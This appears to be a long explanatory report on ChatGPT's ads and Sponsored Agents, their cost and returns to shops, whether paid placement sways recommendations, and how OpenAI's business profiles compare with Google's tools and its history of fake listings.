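A standard ChatGPT ad is a labelled card below an answer, and clicking it opens the advertiser's website. If Tidewater Pets, the invented dog-toy shop, sponsors its agent, clicking the card opens a chat with the agent instead. Someone who asks how to stop a puppy chewing the sofa might get ChatGPT's advice with Tidewater's card underneath. According to *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* (Schwartz, 2026), clicking the card opens a labelled chat, separate from the conversation about the sofa, where the person can ask questions before following a link to the shop's site.

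Only adults on the free tier and the $8-a-month Go plan see ads, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT ads debut as agencies test influence over clicks*. Tidewater can set a budget and a bid, but OpenAI's system decides when to show the card, even for advertisers who buy through an agency, according to OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*. The system tries to match ads to the current conversation. In some countries and with some settings, it may also use the user's "broader ChatGPT experience", according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

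The paid version of the agent came before the free one. Juozas Kaziukėnas found that some advertisers could choose an agent as a campaign type in Ads Manager, the site where businesses set up ChatGPT ads. His description, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads Business Agent Conversation Campaign Type*, closely matches the free builder. The paid agents could also use product feeds and get data through MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard for connecting AI models to other software.

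MarTech's *OpenAI ad experiment could change what happens after the click* adds that the agents could capture leads, usually the contact details of possible customers. Under OpenAI's current rules, the shopper would have to approve sharing those details.

On 16 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it was testing these ads, now called Sponsored Agents, with selected advertisers in the United States. It also announced integrations with HubSpot and Shopify. Companies that keep their customer records in HubSpot can connect a ChatGPT ad account, create ads and follow up leads from there, according to 최 (2026), in *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험*. Shopify merchants in the United States got an app that makes ads from their existing catalog. A week later the app became available in other countries with ChatGPT ads.

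### What advertisers pay

In most campaigns, the advertiser either bids for clicks or names a goal, such as a sale, and lets OpenAI's system look for people likely to reach it. The second method works only if advertisers report their sales to OpenAI, either through a pixel (a piece of code on their websites) or from their own servers.

Few prices paid are public. The largest publicly known account paid $1.72 a click, according to Rijo's *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads* (2026). One agency paid roughly $7, according to Stacked Marketer's *ChatGPT Ads underdeliver, OpenAI’s ad revenue doesn’t, and Claude has a twin* (2026). People clicked the agency's ads only 0.6% of the times they appeared, compared with the 2% it was used to. The two prices are too far apart to treat either as typical.

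It is also unclear what a Sponsored Agent costs, and whether the shop pays when the chat opens or only when the person goes on to its website. If Tidewater paid $1.72 for each chat and a quarter of those people continued to its website, each visit would cost $6.88.

### The growth of ChatGPT advertising

OpenAI first showed ads in the United States on 9 February 2026. It initially worked directly with a small group of advertisers and began opening Ads Manager to American businesses in May. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) noted that this would especially help smaller firms that can't afford to have a big agency do all their ad buying. Ads reached eight more countries between April and August, and the European Union on 24 August.

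A week later, OpenAI announced that ads had reached an annualized run rate of $1 billion, with tens of thousands of advertisers. When OpenAI launched Businesses in ChatGPT in November, Constantin put the number of advertisers at 100,000 but repeated the August revenue figure.

A run rate takes revenue over a recent period, often a month, and scales it up to a year, so a run rate of $1 billion means about $83 million a month. Axios reported in May that OpenAI was aiming for $2.5 billion in 2026. If revenue grew steadily from nothing in February to $83 million a month at the end of August, OpenAI had earned about $280 million by then. To reach its goal, it would have to average about $555 million a month for the rest of the year, nearly seven times the August rate. That looks unlikely, although 100,000 advertisers is a big increase on tens of thousands.

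The longer-term goal is $100 billion a year by 2030, a hundred times the August rate.

### What shops get for their money

Whether OpenAI can get close to that depends on whether ads bring in sales. The best evidence so far is *Can Advertising Fund Free AI?*, an October 2026 working paper by Maximilian Kaiser (Vienna University of Economics and Business) and Christian Schulze (Frankfurt School of Finance & Management). It uses sales data from online shops to compare visits from ChatGPT ads with visits from Google search ads. The Frankfurt School reports the main results in *ChatGPT advertising delivers more than six times less value for money* (2026).

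| | ChatGPT ads | Google search ads |
|---|---|---|
| Visits that ended in a purchase | 0.37% | 1.17% |
| Revenue per visit | $0.89 | $2.45 |
| Cost per click | $1.72 | About $0.72 (implied) |
| Revenue per dollar spent on ads | $0.52 | $3.40 |

A visit from a ChatGPT ad brought in 64% less revenue than one from a Google ad. The difference seems to come from fewer purchases, since the figures imply an average order of about $240 from ChatGPT and $210 from Google. A ChatGPT click would have to cost about $0.26 to give shops the same return as a Google click.

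The 64% figure is more reliable than the comparison of returns, which depends on the $1.72 a click that one account paid. At $7 a click, a dollar spent on ChatGPT ads would bring in about 13 cents.

At these averages, with a conversion rate of 0.37%, Tidewater would need about 270 clicks to make one sale, so it would spend about $465 to sell a $12 rope. Google ads would cost it about $62 per sale, which is also far more than the rope's price. Ads at these prices make sense for shops with expensive goods or customers who come back for years.

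OpenAI reports a better result for one online shop, whose ads returned three times what it spent over 28 days. This need not contradict the average the researchers measured, because OpenAI chose a successful case.

The advertising comparison used data from 387 websites, of which 102 had complete revenue figures. Of those 102, 82% recorded no purchases from their ChatGPT ads. Small trials may partly explain this. A shop that got only 50 clicks would have an 83% chance of no sales at the average ChatGPT purchase rate, and a 56% chance even at Google's.

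The researchers also didn't randomly assign people to see one kind of ad or the other. Someone who types "cotton rope dog toy" into Google may have already decided to buy, while someone asking ChatGPT about a chewed sofa may not have thought of buying a toy. That explains some of the gap, but advertisers still face it.

Website analytics may also credit Google with sales that began in ChatGPT. Search Engine Land, reporting on a study by Visibility Labs, says many people get a recommendation from ChatGPT, then search for the brand on Google before buying. If someone does this after seeing a ChatGPT ad, the shop's analytics may count the purchase as a Google sale. It would take many such purchases to close a 64% gap.

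The data ended on 22 August, before OpenAI announced the Sponsored Agents test, so the results are for ordinary ads. An agent might do better because it can answer a hesitant shopper's questions. According to EMARKETER's *OpenAI and Smartly partnership is a glimpse at the future*, Smartly, an advertising technology company that works with OpenAI, says its chat ads on Meta's platforms produce five times more sales than Meta's basic ads. Smartly sells these ads, so its figure is probably too high. Even if Sponsored Agents multiplied revenue per click by five, at $1.72 a click they would return about $2.59 for each dollar spent, still less than Google's $3.40.

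### What happened to unpaid visits

Kaiser and Schulze also checked whether ads affected shops' unpaid visits from ChatGPT. They used data on 1,898 shops and nearly 10 billion visits over 60 weeks. OpenAI had introduced ads country by country, and the European Union had none until two days after the data ended, so the researchers could use it as a comparison group.

Suppose ChatGPT's unpaid links sent a shop 1,000 Canadian and 1,000 German visitors a week before ads reached Canada, and 1,020 and 1,100 afterwards. Canadian visits would then be about 7% lower than if they had grown as fast as German visits. The researchers made many such comparisons. They measured ChatGPT visits against unpaid Google visits to the same shop so that a bad week for the shop would cancel out.

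Unpaid visits fell by an estimated 6% to 8% after ads arrived. The people who still came were as likely to buy as before.

The cause is less certain. Some people may have clicked an ad instead of an unpaid link. If so, shops as a group may have lost few visits but paid for some that used to be free. Ads may also have discouraged people from using ChatGPT for shopping, or OpenAI may have changed something else in those countries at about the same time.

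A small shop would not notice a 7% fall, which would be less than two clicks in OpenAI's example of 24 website clicks a month.

### Whether paying affects recommendations

OpenAI says that paying doesn't change how often ChatGPT recommends a business, according to a Digiday report that Constantin cites. OpenAI made the same promise about ads in general before it launched Business Agents, saying in the subtitle of *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that they "don't change ChatGPT answers."

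The claim is plausible because ChatGPT can write an answer without any information about who has paid, and a separate system can then choose a card to put below it. But outsiders can't see what information goes into the model, so they have to trust OpenAI or look for signs of paid influence in the answers.

They can see which ads appear and how often. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows*, reported on data from American desktop users, who were also seeing ads more often in conversations about retail. They can also record which companies ChatGPT names. But finding that advertisers appear in more unpaid answers than other companies wouldn't prove much, because famous brands are more likely both to advertise and to be recommended anyway.

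An experiment could separate the two. Researchers would find a few hundred similar shops that wanted to advertise, randomly choose half to start immediately, and ask the others to wait three months. They would then ask ChatGPT the same shopping questions many times and count how often it recommended shops from each group, ignoring the ads. If it recommended shops from the waiting group in 30% of answers, the researchers would need about 3,800 answers for each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rate of 33% for the advertisers. They would need more in practice, because answers to the same question tend to be alike.

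OpenAI could run this experiment much more easily than anyone else, or let an independent auditor inspect the system that produces the answers. An audit would be more convincing because it could also rule out effects too small for the experiment to detect.

Even if an audit found that OpenAI had kept its promise, advertisers could still gain visibility in unpaid answers indirectly. They can use product feeds in their campaigns, and a shop that prepares a feed for its ads may send the same data to Business Hub. Better data may then help the shop appear in unpaid answers, as OpenAI's earlier documentation suggests.

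A recommendation from ChatGPT is valuable, so the worry about OpenAI's incentives is understandable. Similarweb, which measures web traffic, studied Americans who had asked ChatGPT about finance, travel or beauty and been recommended a particular brand. Over the following week, they were 2.5 times more likely to visit that brand's site than a direct competitor's, according to Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT recommendations drive more brand website visits*. Some of the difference may be because ChatGPT tends to recommend brands that people would have chosen anyway, although the study excluded anyone who had named the brand or visited its site in the previous four weeks.

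Advertisers would presumably pay more for a place in the answer than for a card below it. Schulze describes "a fundamental trade-off" in which putting ads closer to the answers could make the ads more effective but could also reduce users' trust in OpenAI. The pressure to move ads closer may grow. Ads bring in about $1 a year for each free user, while the computing to serve that user costs about $5, according to figures in the working paper that Rijo reports. OpenAI's projections for 2030 imply that ads would bring in about $40 a year for each free user.

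OpenAI also has a strong reason to keep its promise, since people who stopped trusting ChatGPT's recommendations might use it less or cancel paid subscriptions. But this incentive protects shoppers only if they can tell when a recommendation has been paid for. In the e-book experiment, most people didn't notice that the chatbot was steering them.

### Where shoppers pay

Shoppers now pay on the seller's website, but they could once pay inside ChatGPT. In September 2025 OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let American users buy from sellers on the online marketplace Etsy without leaving the chat. The seller handled the order and paid OpenAI a fee on each sale.

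A merchant's deal with OpenAI could also affect which seller a shopper saw first. OpenAI promised that products with Instant Checkout wouldn't get preference, but said that when ranking merchants that sold the same product, ChatGPT would consider whether each offered Instant Checkout.

OpenAI ended Instant Checkout earlier in 2026, according to EconoTimes, which doesn't give the reason. The feature had drawbacks for sellers. At first it could sell only one item at a time, whereas a shop's own checkout can handle a full basket, discount codes and loyalty points. Sellers also learned little about their customers. Digiday's *‘It’s like Google all over again’* quotes OpenAI as saying that merchants would receive "only the information required to complete the order". A shop that wants repeat customers would usually rather have them buy on its own site.

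OpenAI is working with Visa on payments by AI agents, Constantin reports. The details could still change, but such systems basically work by having a shopper approve a purchase, which the AI then makes with the shopper's card. The terrier's owner could tell ChatGPT to buy the rope if it costs no more than $12, and wouldn't have to fill in a form on Tidewater's website.

If these payments worked with shops' existing checkouts, Tidewater wouldn't need to build a special connection to ChatGPT, which might avoid one problem with Instant Checkout. But the payments would create new problems. For example, if the AI bought the large rope instead of the medium one, the shopper, Tidewater, OpenAI and the card issuer might disagree about who should pay for the return.

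Payments through ChatGPT could also help OpenAI sell ads. OpenAI could see that someone who clicked Tidewater's ad then bought the rope, even if the shop had never installed a tracking pixel.

It is hard to say how many purchases are involved. Shopify's 3.3-fold rise in orders from AI searches covers AI services in general, and its importance depends on the undisclosed starting point. If total orders have stayed about the same over the past year, a starting share of one order in 1,000 would now be about one in 300, and a starting share of one in 20 would now be about one in six.

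Older data suggest that ChatGPT's share of online purchases started low. In *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites*, Kaiser and Schulze studied 973 shops from August 2024 to July 2025. They counted more than 50,000 purchases after unpaid visits from ChatGPT and 164 million from other channels, a ratio of about one to 3,300. If ChatGPT's share had since risen to 3.3 times that level, it would still be about one in 1,000. The real share may be higher, since analytics miss some sales that began in ChatGPT.

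### Why OpenAI gives the tools away

One explanation for the free program is that it improves ChatGPT's answers. A shop's owner is the best source on its opening hours, and a daily feed gives more reliable prices than an old web page. Companies can join without buying ads, and OpenAI has opened profiles to charities, many of which will never buy ads. OpenAI also doesn't let businesses read shoppers' chats, although many advertisers would like to.

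The other explanation is that OpenAI wants to recruit advertisers. By the time Tidewater's owner finishes setting up, OpenAI has verified the shop, received its catalog and helped build its agent. The owner needs little more than a budget to start advertising. Digiday's source for OpenAI's position on charging for the tools was Benji Shomair, OpenAI's vice president of monetization, which also fits this explanation.

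The order of events supports the second explanation, at least for agents. According to Digiday's summary, OpenAI hinted at formats beyond "static messages and links" when it first announced its plans for ads. It then built agents into Ads Manager, tested them with advertisers, and only afterwards offered a free version to other businesses.

The first explanation fits profiles and product feeds better, because they can improve an answer even if the company spends nothing. A Business Agent does little for ChatGPT's own answers, since its chats are separate from them. It may do more for OpenAI's ads, which on average bring shops about half of what they cost.

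## How ChatGPT business profiles compare with Google's

Google also gives businesses free listings and statistics and makes most of its money from ads. It splits its tools for businesses among several products. A pet shop with premises manages its listing in Google Business Profile, uses Search Console to check how its website performs in search results, and sends its product list to Merchant Center. Business Hub offers more limited versions of all three in one place.

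The two companies also started with different kinds of business in mind. Google built Business Profile for businesses that meet customers in person, so a dog groomer who works from a van can have one, even without a website, but Tidewater Pets, the invented online dog-toy shop, can't. In Business Hub, Tidewater can add itself, while the groomer can usually claim a profile only if ChatGPT already lists the business.

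### How a Google Business Profile works

A Google Business Profile is the panel in Google Search and Maps that shows a business's hours, phone number, photos and reviews. The owner claims an existing profile or adds a new one, then proves a connection to the business. Google chooses the verification method based on factors such as the type of business and its region, and sometimes requires more than one. The methods include a code sent by phone, text or email; a live video call; and a postcard with a five-digit code, mailed to the business's address.

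Google recommends a recorded video to owners who have that option. According to Google's *Verify your business with a video recording*, the owner has to film it live on a phone, without cuts, for at least 30 seconds. The groomer would film a street sign near home, the clippers and dryer, and then unlock the van with the business's name on it. These shots show where the business is, that it exists and that the person filming runs it. The review takes up to five business days.

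OpenAI's checks focus more than Google's on who the owner is and whether that person controls the phone number or web domain. A passport gives OpenAI someone to hold responsible, but it doesn't show that the owner has, for example, a van, which Google's video does. Google tells owners to leave ID numbers out of the video.

Once verified, the groomer can edit the business's name, category, description, hours and service area, add photos and videos, and list attributes such as Wi-Fi or outdoor seating. But Google relies on visitors' opinions for subjective attributes, such as whether a place is popular with locals. Owners can't delete bad reviews, though they can reply to them or report any that break the rules.

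Google ranks local results mainly by how well a business matches the search, how close it is and how well known it is. Businesses can't pay for a higher place in the free results, but they can buy ads that appear above those results. Ranking by distance helps small firms, because a groomer two miles away can appear above a famous one 20 miles away.

### Statistics about calls and directions

Much of what a local business wants from a listing happens offline, and Google's statistics reflect this by including direction requests and taps on the call button, along with bookings, messages and website clicks. The number of call taps may be higher than the number of conversations, and the same applies to website clicks and visits in Business Hub.

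Google counts each viewer of a profile at most once a day. Someone who checks the groomer's hours three times on Monday and once on Tuesday adds two views. Google also adjusts direction requests for repeated taps, cancellations and spam. These details make Google's numbers easier to interpret than OpenAI's mentions, because it is unclear how OpenAI counts repeats.

The profile's statistics also include the search terms that led people to it, according to *Google Business Profile Insights and Performance*, a guide from BrightLocal, which sells local-marketing software. If many of the groomer's visitors had typed "dog nail trimming", the groomer could add that service to the description. Business Hub would show the groomer a general topic at most.

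### Search Console and Merchant Center

Tidewater can use Search Console because the tool is for websites. It shows the searches in which a site appeared, how often people clicked, and the site's average position in the results. It keeps 16 months of data, so the owner can compare this Christmas with the last one, whereas Business Hub goes back 28 days.

Search Console also protects privacy, but by leaving out rare searches. The same rule would hide nearly every question to ChatGPT, because two people rarely word a long question the same way. That may be why OpenAI shows only broad topics.

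Microsoft shows site owners a little more. In February 2026 it added a report to Bing Webmaster Tools, its version of Search Console, on how often its Copilot assistant and other AI answers cite a site. The report includes a sample of the phrases the AI searched for when it found the site's pages. These phrases are shorter than users' questions and less likely to contain private details. OpenAI could do something similar, since ChatGPT also sends queries to a search provider.

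Sellers send Google their product feeds through Merchant Center. Tidewater's feed would contain much the same information as the one it sends to OpenAI. In January 2026, Google's *New tech and tools for retailers to succeed* announced dozens of new fields for AI answers, including fields for answers to common questions, compatible accessories and substitutes.

Merchant Center also has a report that compares a brand's "share of voice" in Google's AI services with that of similar brands, according to Google's *How we’re helping retailers thrive with new Universal Commerce Protocol features* (2026). The lack of such a report is one of the biggest gaps in Business Hub. Share of voice usually means a brand's share of all the appearances by a group of competitors. If Tidewater accounted for 30 of the group's 200 appearances, its share would be 15%. If its appearances then fell to 20 and the group's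 total fell to 133, its share would still be about 15%. The drop would probably be due to fewer people asking about dog toys, so the owner could leave the website alone.

Google began offering the report to American merchants in July 2026 and had extended it to Australia, Canada, India and New Zealand by early September, as Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Expands Merchant Center AI Performance Insights*.

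The table compares the two sets of tools as of early December 2026.

| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Who can claim a profile | Eligible online businesses, and some local businesses that ChatGPT already lists | Businesses that serve customers in person, at their premises or elsewhere |
| Local shops without a website | Sometimes, for example by phone | Yes |
| Reviews | Sellers can include product ratings in a feed | Customers review the business, and the owner can reply |
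| Product data | Feed or Shopify connection in Business Hub | Feed or store connection in Merchant Center |
| What people asked | Top five topics | Search terms, except rare ones |
| Comparison with competitors | No | Yes, for AI results in five countries |
| Customer chat | Business Agent, for eligible US online sellers and services | Business Agent, for eligible US retailers |
| Ads | Cards below ChatGPT's answers, some of which open an agent | Ads in Search, Maps and AI answers, some of which contain an agent |
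| Price of the basic tools | Free during the beta | Free |

Mark Neely, a business adviser in Sydney, expects OpenAI's free profiles to matter less over time. *Business representation inside ChatGPT* (Neely, 2026) compares them with Google My Business, the old name for Google Business Profile, and argues that platforms turn free listings into paid channels. Google's history supports only part of this. Its profiles are still free after more than a decade, but ads now often appear above free listings. A shop could lose visibility in ChatGPT in the same way, even if its profile stays free.

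### Google's chat agents

Google had a feature called Business Agent ten months before OpenAI did. In 2025 it added a chat feature to retailers' brand profiles in the United States, Canada, Australia and India. A brand profile is a panel in Google Search about a retailer. Retailers don't need physical premises to have one, so it is the closest thing Google has to Tidewater's profile in ChatGPT.

The more customizable version, Business Agent, launched in the United States on 12 January 2026 with Lowe's, Michaels, Poshmark, Reebok and other retailers, according to Search Engine Journal. Shoppers who search for the brand can click "Ask" to question the agent, which uses Google's Gemini models and the shop's Merchant Center data and website. A shop can set the agent's tone, greeting and colors, suggest opening questions and add contact details for customers who need a person.

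Google shows shoppers a standard, Google-branded agent until the retailer customizes it, according to Google's *Get started with Business Agent*. An agent may therefore answer an eligible retailer's customers before anyone at the retailer has looked at the agent. In ChatGPT, the chat button appears only after a business has created an agent.

Google's agent starts from Merchant Center, which already holds a shop's product listings. This reduces the risk of what happened with Chewy, whose agent told a shopper that it had no live product catalog. *Meet Business Agent*, a blog post from the early-access period, lists a minimum of 50 approved products among the conditions for customizing the agent. If that still applies, a shop with 40 products can't customize Google's agent, though it could apply for OpenAI's.

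Shoppers also reach the two agents at different points. Google's button appears when someone searches for a brand by name, and few people will search for Tidewater unless they already know it. In ChatGPT, someone could ask about puppy toys, see Tidewater in the answer, open its profile and start a chat. So OpenAI's agent could be more useful to an unknown shop, but only if ChatGPT mentions the shop in its answers.

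Google also put agents into ads before OpenAI did. In May 2026, it announced Business Agent for Leads, which lets people chat with an agent inside an ad. In Google's example, a student comparing universities clicks "Chat" and asks questions instead of filling in a form. The product launched as an open beta for American advertisers, according to TechWyse's *Google Launches Ask Advisor, New AI Mode Ad Formats*, and is also in beta in India. OpenAI announced its test of Sponsored Agents four months later.

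Google is also testing ads within its AI's lists of recommendations. ChatGPT's ads appear below the answer, where they are easier to tell apart from its recommendations. When AI Mode, the chat version of Google Search, lists suggestions, the list can include an ad called a "Highlighted Answer", according to Google's *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026). The ad is labelled "Sponsored", but in the experiment with sponsored e-books, such a label made little difference to what people chose.

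### Checkout and calls to local shops

OpenAI gave up its own checkout in 2026, while Google expanded its checkout throughout the year. Google's checkout uses the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a shared set of rules that lets AI services and shops' software exchange orders. Google developed UCP with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart. A shopper can ask AI Mode about rugs, choose one and pay with Google Pay without visiting the shop's website, but the retailer remains the seller.

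Canadian shoppers were due to get this checkout in AI Mode and the Gemini app in November, according to *Google Brings UCP Direct Checkout To AI Mode In Canada* (Osmundson, 2026). By 1 December, AI Mode also offered it in Australia and India, according to *Google Expands AI Mode Purchases To US, Australia, and India* (Schwartz, 2026).

Google's AI services use its local listings too. In October 2025, Google began letting developers connect Gemini to Maps data on more than 250 million places. It also launched a feature in the United States that phones nearby shops on a shopper's behalf to ask about stock and prices. Search Engine Journal expected the feature to favor shops with reliable inventory data and complete profiles.

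Meta offers AI assistants that answer a business's customers in WhatsApp and Messenger, which matters most for businesses without websites. A groomer who already arranges appointments there may have little need for an agent in ChatGPT.

### Whether ChatGPT challenges Google

Lacsina's headline on launch day was "ChatGPT takes on Google with new business profiles". The profiles look similar to Google's. Local search analyst Greg Sterling nicknamed the new product "ChatGBP", after the common abbreviation for Google Business Profile, in *ChatGBP, AI Sidebar, Google Says 99% Use It, Yahoo AI, the Broligarchs* (Sterling, 2026). However, ChatGPT's profiles will only challenge Google's if people use them instead.

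ChatGPT might challenge Google partly because it reaches 1.2 billion people a week. It also handles some questions better than a list of links does. For example, the owner of an old terrier can describe the dog's teeth and size, give a budget, and then ask follow-up questions. Neely points out that customers may never see a list of options, because the assistant recommends something instead. A shop that ChatGPT leaves out may lose the chance it would have had on Google to be found further down the results.

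Business Hub also gives companies their first direct evidence of what this audience is worth to them. Sterling calls the data "pretty thin" but thinks businesses should probably claim a profile. He also suspects that doing so will improve their visibility, although nobody seems to have tested this yet and OpenAI doesn't guarantee them a place in ChatGPT's answers.

Shopping makes up a much smaller share of ChatGPT's use, however. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025), a study by OpenAI and academic economists, found that about 2.1% of messages were about products people could buy. In July 2025, ChatGPT's roughly 700 million weekly users sent about 2.5 billion messages a day, so roughly 50 million a day were about products. If product messages have grown in line with the number of users, there are now about 90 million a day.

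Google says people shop across its services more than a billion times a day. The two figures measure different things, and Google's definition of shopping is probably broad. One ChatGPT conversation can also contain several messages about the same product, which inflates ChatGPT's figure. Still, differences in definition alone are unlikely to explain a gap of more than ten to one.

The sales gap was even wider in Kaiser and Schulze's older data, where other channels produced about 3,300 times as many purchases as unpaid visits from ChatGPT did.

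Google reports more than two billion "direct connections" a month for local businesses in 2024, including phone calls. OpenAI hasn't published a comparable total. Google has an advantage because people are used to getting to places with Maps, and habits like this change slowly. Someone who needs an open pharmacy in a strange city wants to know how far away it is and which way to walk, and probably already has Maps on their phone.

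Google also has years of customer reviews. ChatGPT can summarize reviews it finds on the web, but it depends on other companies to collect them.

ChatGPT may get some of its local information from Google. When panels about local businesses appeared in ChatGPT in December 2025, a user named Brad Brewer wrote that he had changed the web address on a Google Business Profile and "it updated instantly in ChatGPT", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Gains Local Knowledge Panels* (2025). This suggests ChatGPT looked up the listing, or a very recent copy of it, when someone opened the panel. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this, and one edit is weak evidence.

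Other information in the panels was out of date. Stan Ventures describes a panel with a photo of an office the company had left nearly 20 years earlier. ChatGPT was probably combining several sources of different ages, so for now the groomer should keep the Google profile accurate even if every new customer comes from ChatGPT.

The evidence suggests that ChatGPT challenges Google in some kinds of search but not others. ChatGPT is strongest where people need to think about what to buy and the seller can ship it anywhere, which describes Tidewater's customers fairly well. It is weaker where customers already know what they want and need it nearby. Google is also adding chat, agents and checkout to a service that already has maps and reviews, so people who come to prefer asking an AI may still use Google's.

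### What Google's fake listings suggest for OpenAI

Any directory that sends customers to businesses attracts people who try to get those customers dishonestly. In 2024, Google blocked or removed more than 12 million fake Business Profiles, about 33,000 a day, and more than 240 million reviews that broke its rules.

These totals don't show how many fakes got through. Google reported that it took down more than three million fake profiles in 2018, over 90% of them before anyone could see them. That leaves up to about 300,000 that the public could have seen, plus any that Google never found. Experts surveyed for a 2019 *Wall Street Journal* article estimated that Google Maps contained about 11 million false listings on a typical day.

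*Pinning Down Abuse on Google Maps* (Huang, Grundman and colleagues, 2017) studied more than 100,000 listings that Google had suspended for abuse. About 40% were for services that come to the customer, such as locksmiths and plumbers. A fraudster could rent mailboxes across a city, collect Google's verification postcards there and create what looked like a dozen local firms, all of whose calls went to one place. A customer who called would hear a low price, and the worker who arrived would demand far more.

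In about one in ten of the fake listings, a fraudster had claimed a real business's profile, often a hotel's or restaurant's, and changed the website link to a booking page that earned the fraudster a commission. This fraud is hard to notice because customers still arrive. If someone did the same to Tidewater's profile in ChatGPT, the shop's orders might look normal while it paid commission on sales it would otherwise have made without a fee.

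The postcard scheme worked because a mailbox proved so little about the business. Phone numbers and web domains are also cheap, so OpenAI has to rely mainly on its identity check to stop fraud. One person can't easily use the same passport to verify 50 locksmiths, but fraudsters can pay other people to lend their names, and even a good check misses some fraud. If OpenAI received five million claims, 2% were fraudulent and its checks stopped 95% of those, it would still give checkmarks to 5,000 fraudulent profiles. The checkmark would make them more convincing than fake profiles without one.

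OpenAI's limits on new local listings offer some protection for now, since they make it hard to add a fake locksmith to Business Hub. But ChatGPT could still name a fake locksmith that it finds in another company's directory. Customers couldn't identify the fake by its missing checkmark, because most honest locksmiths won't have claimed their profiles yet either.

Fake reviews are a similar problem. A shop can't fill its ChatGPT profile with fake reviews if the profile doesn't collect reviews, but ChatGPT also uses reviews from other sites when it recommends businesses. Google can check a reviewer's account for suspicious activity, such as reviewing 40 plumbers in 12 cities in a week. ChatGPT may have only the text of the reviews, which a language model can now fake very well.

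Removing suspicious reviews can also hurt honest businesses, because some of those reviews are real. Sterling reports that Reviewflowz, which makes review-management software, and Cartelis tracked nearly five million reviews in the United States and Europe to study which ones Google removes. Tracking can show that a review has disappeared, but not whether a real customer wrote it. An honest groomer who loses 20 good reviews on Google could also look less trustworthy to ChatGPT.
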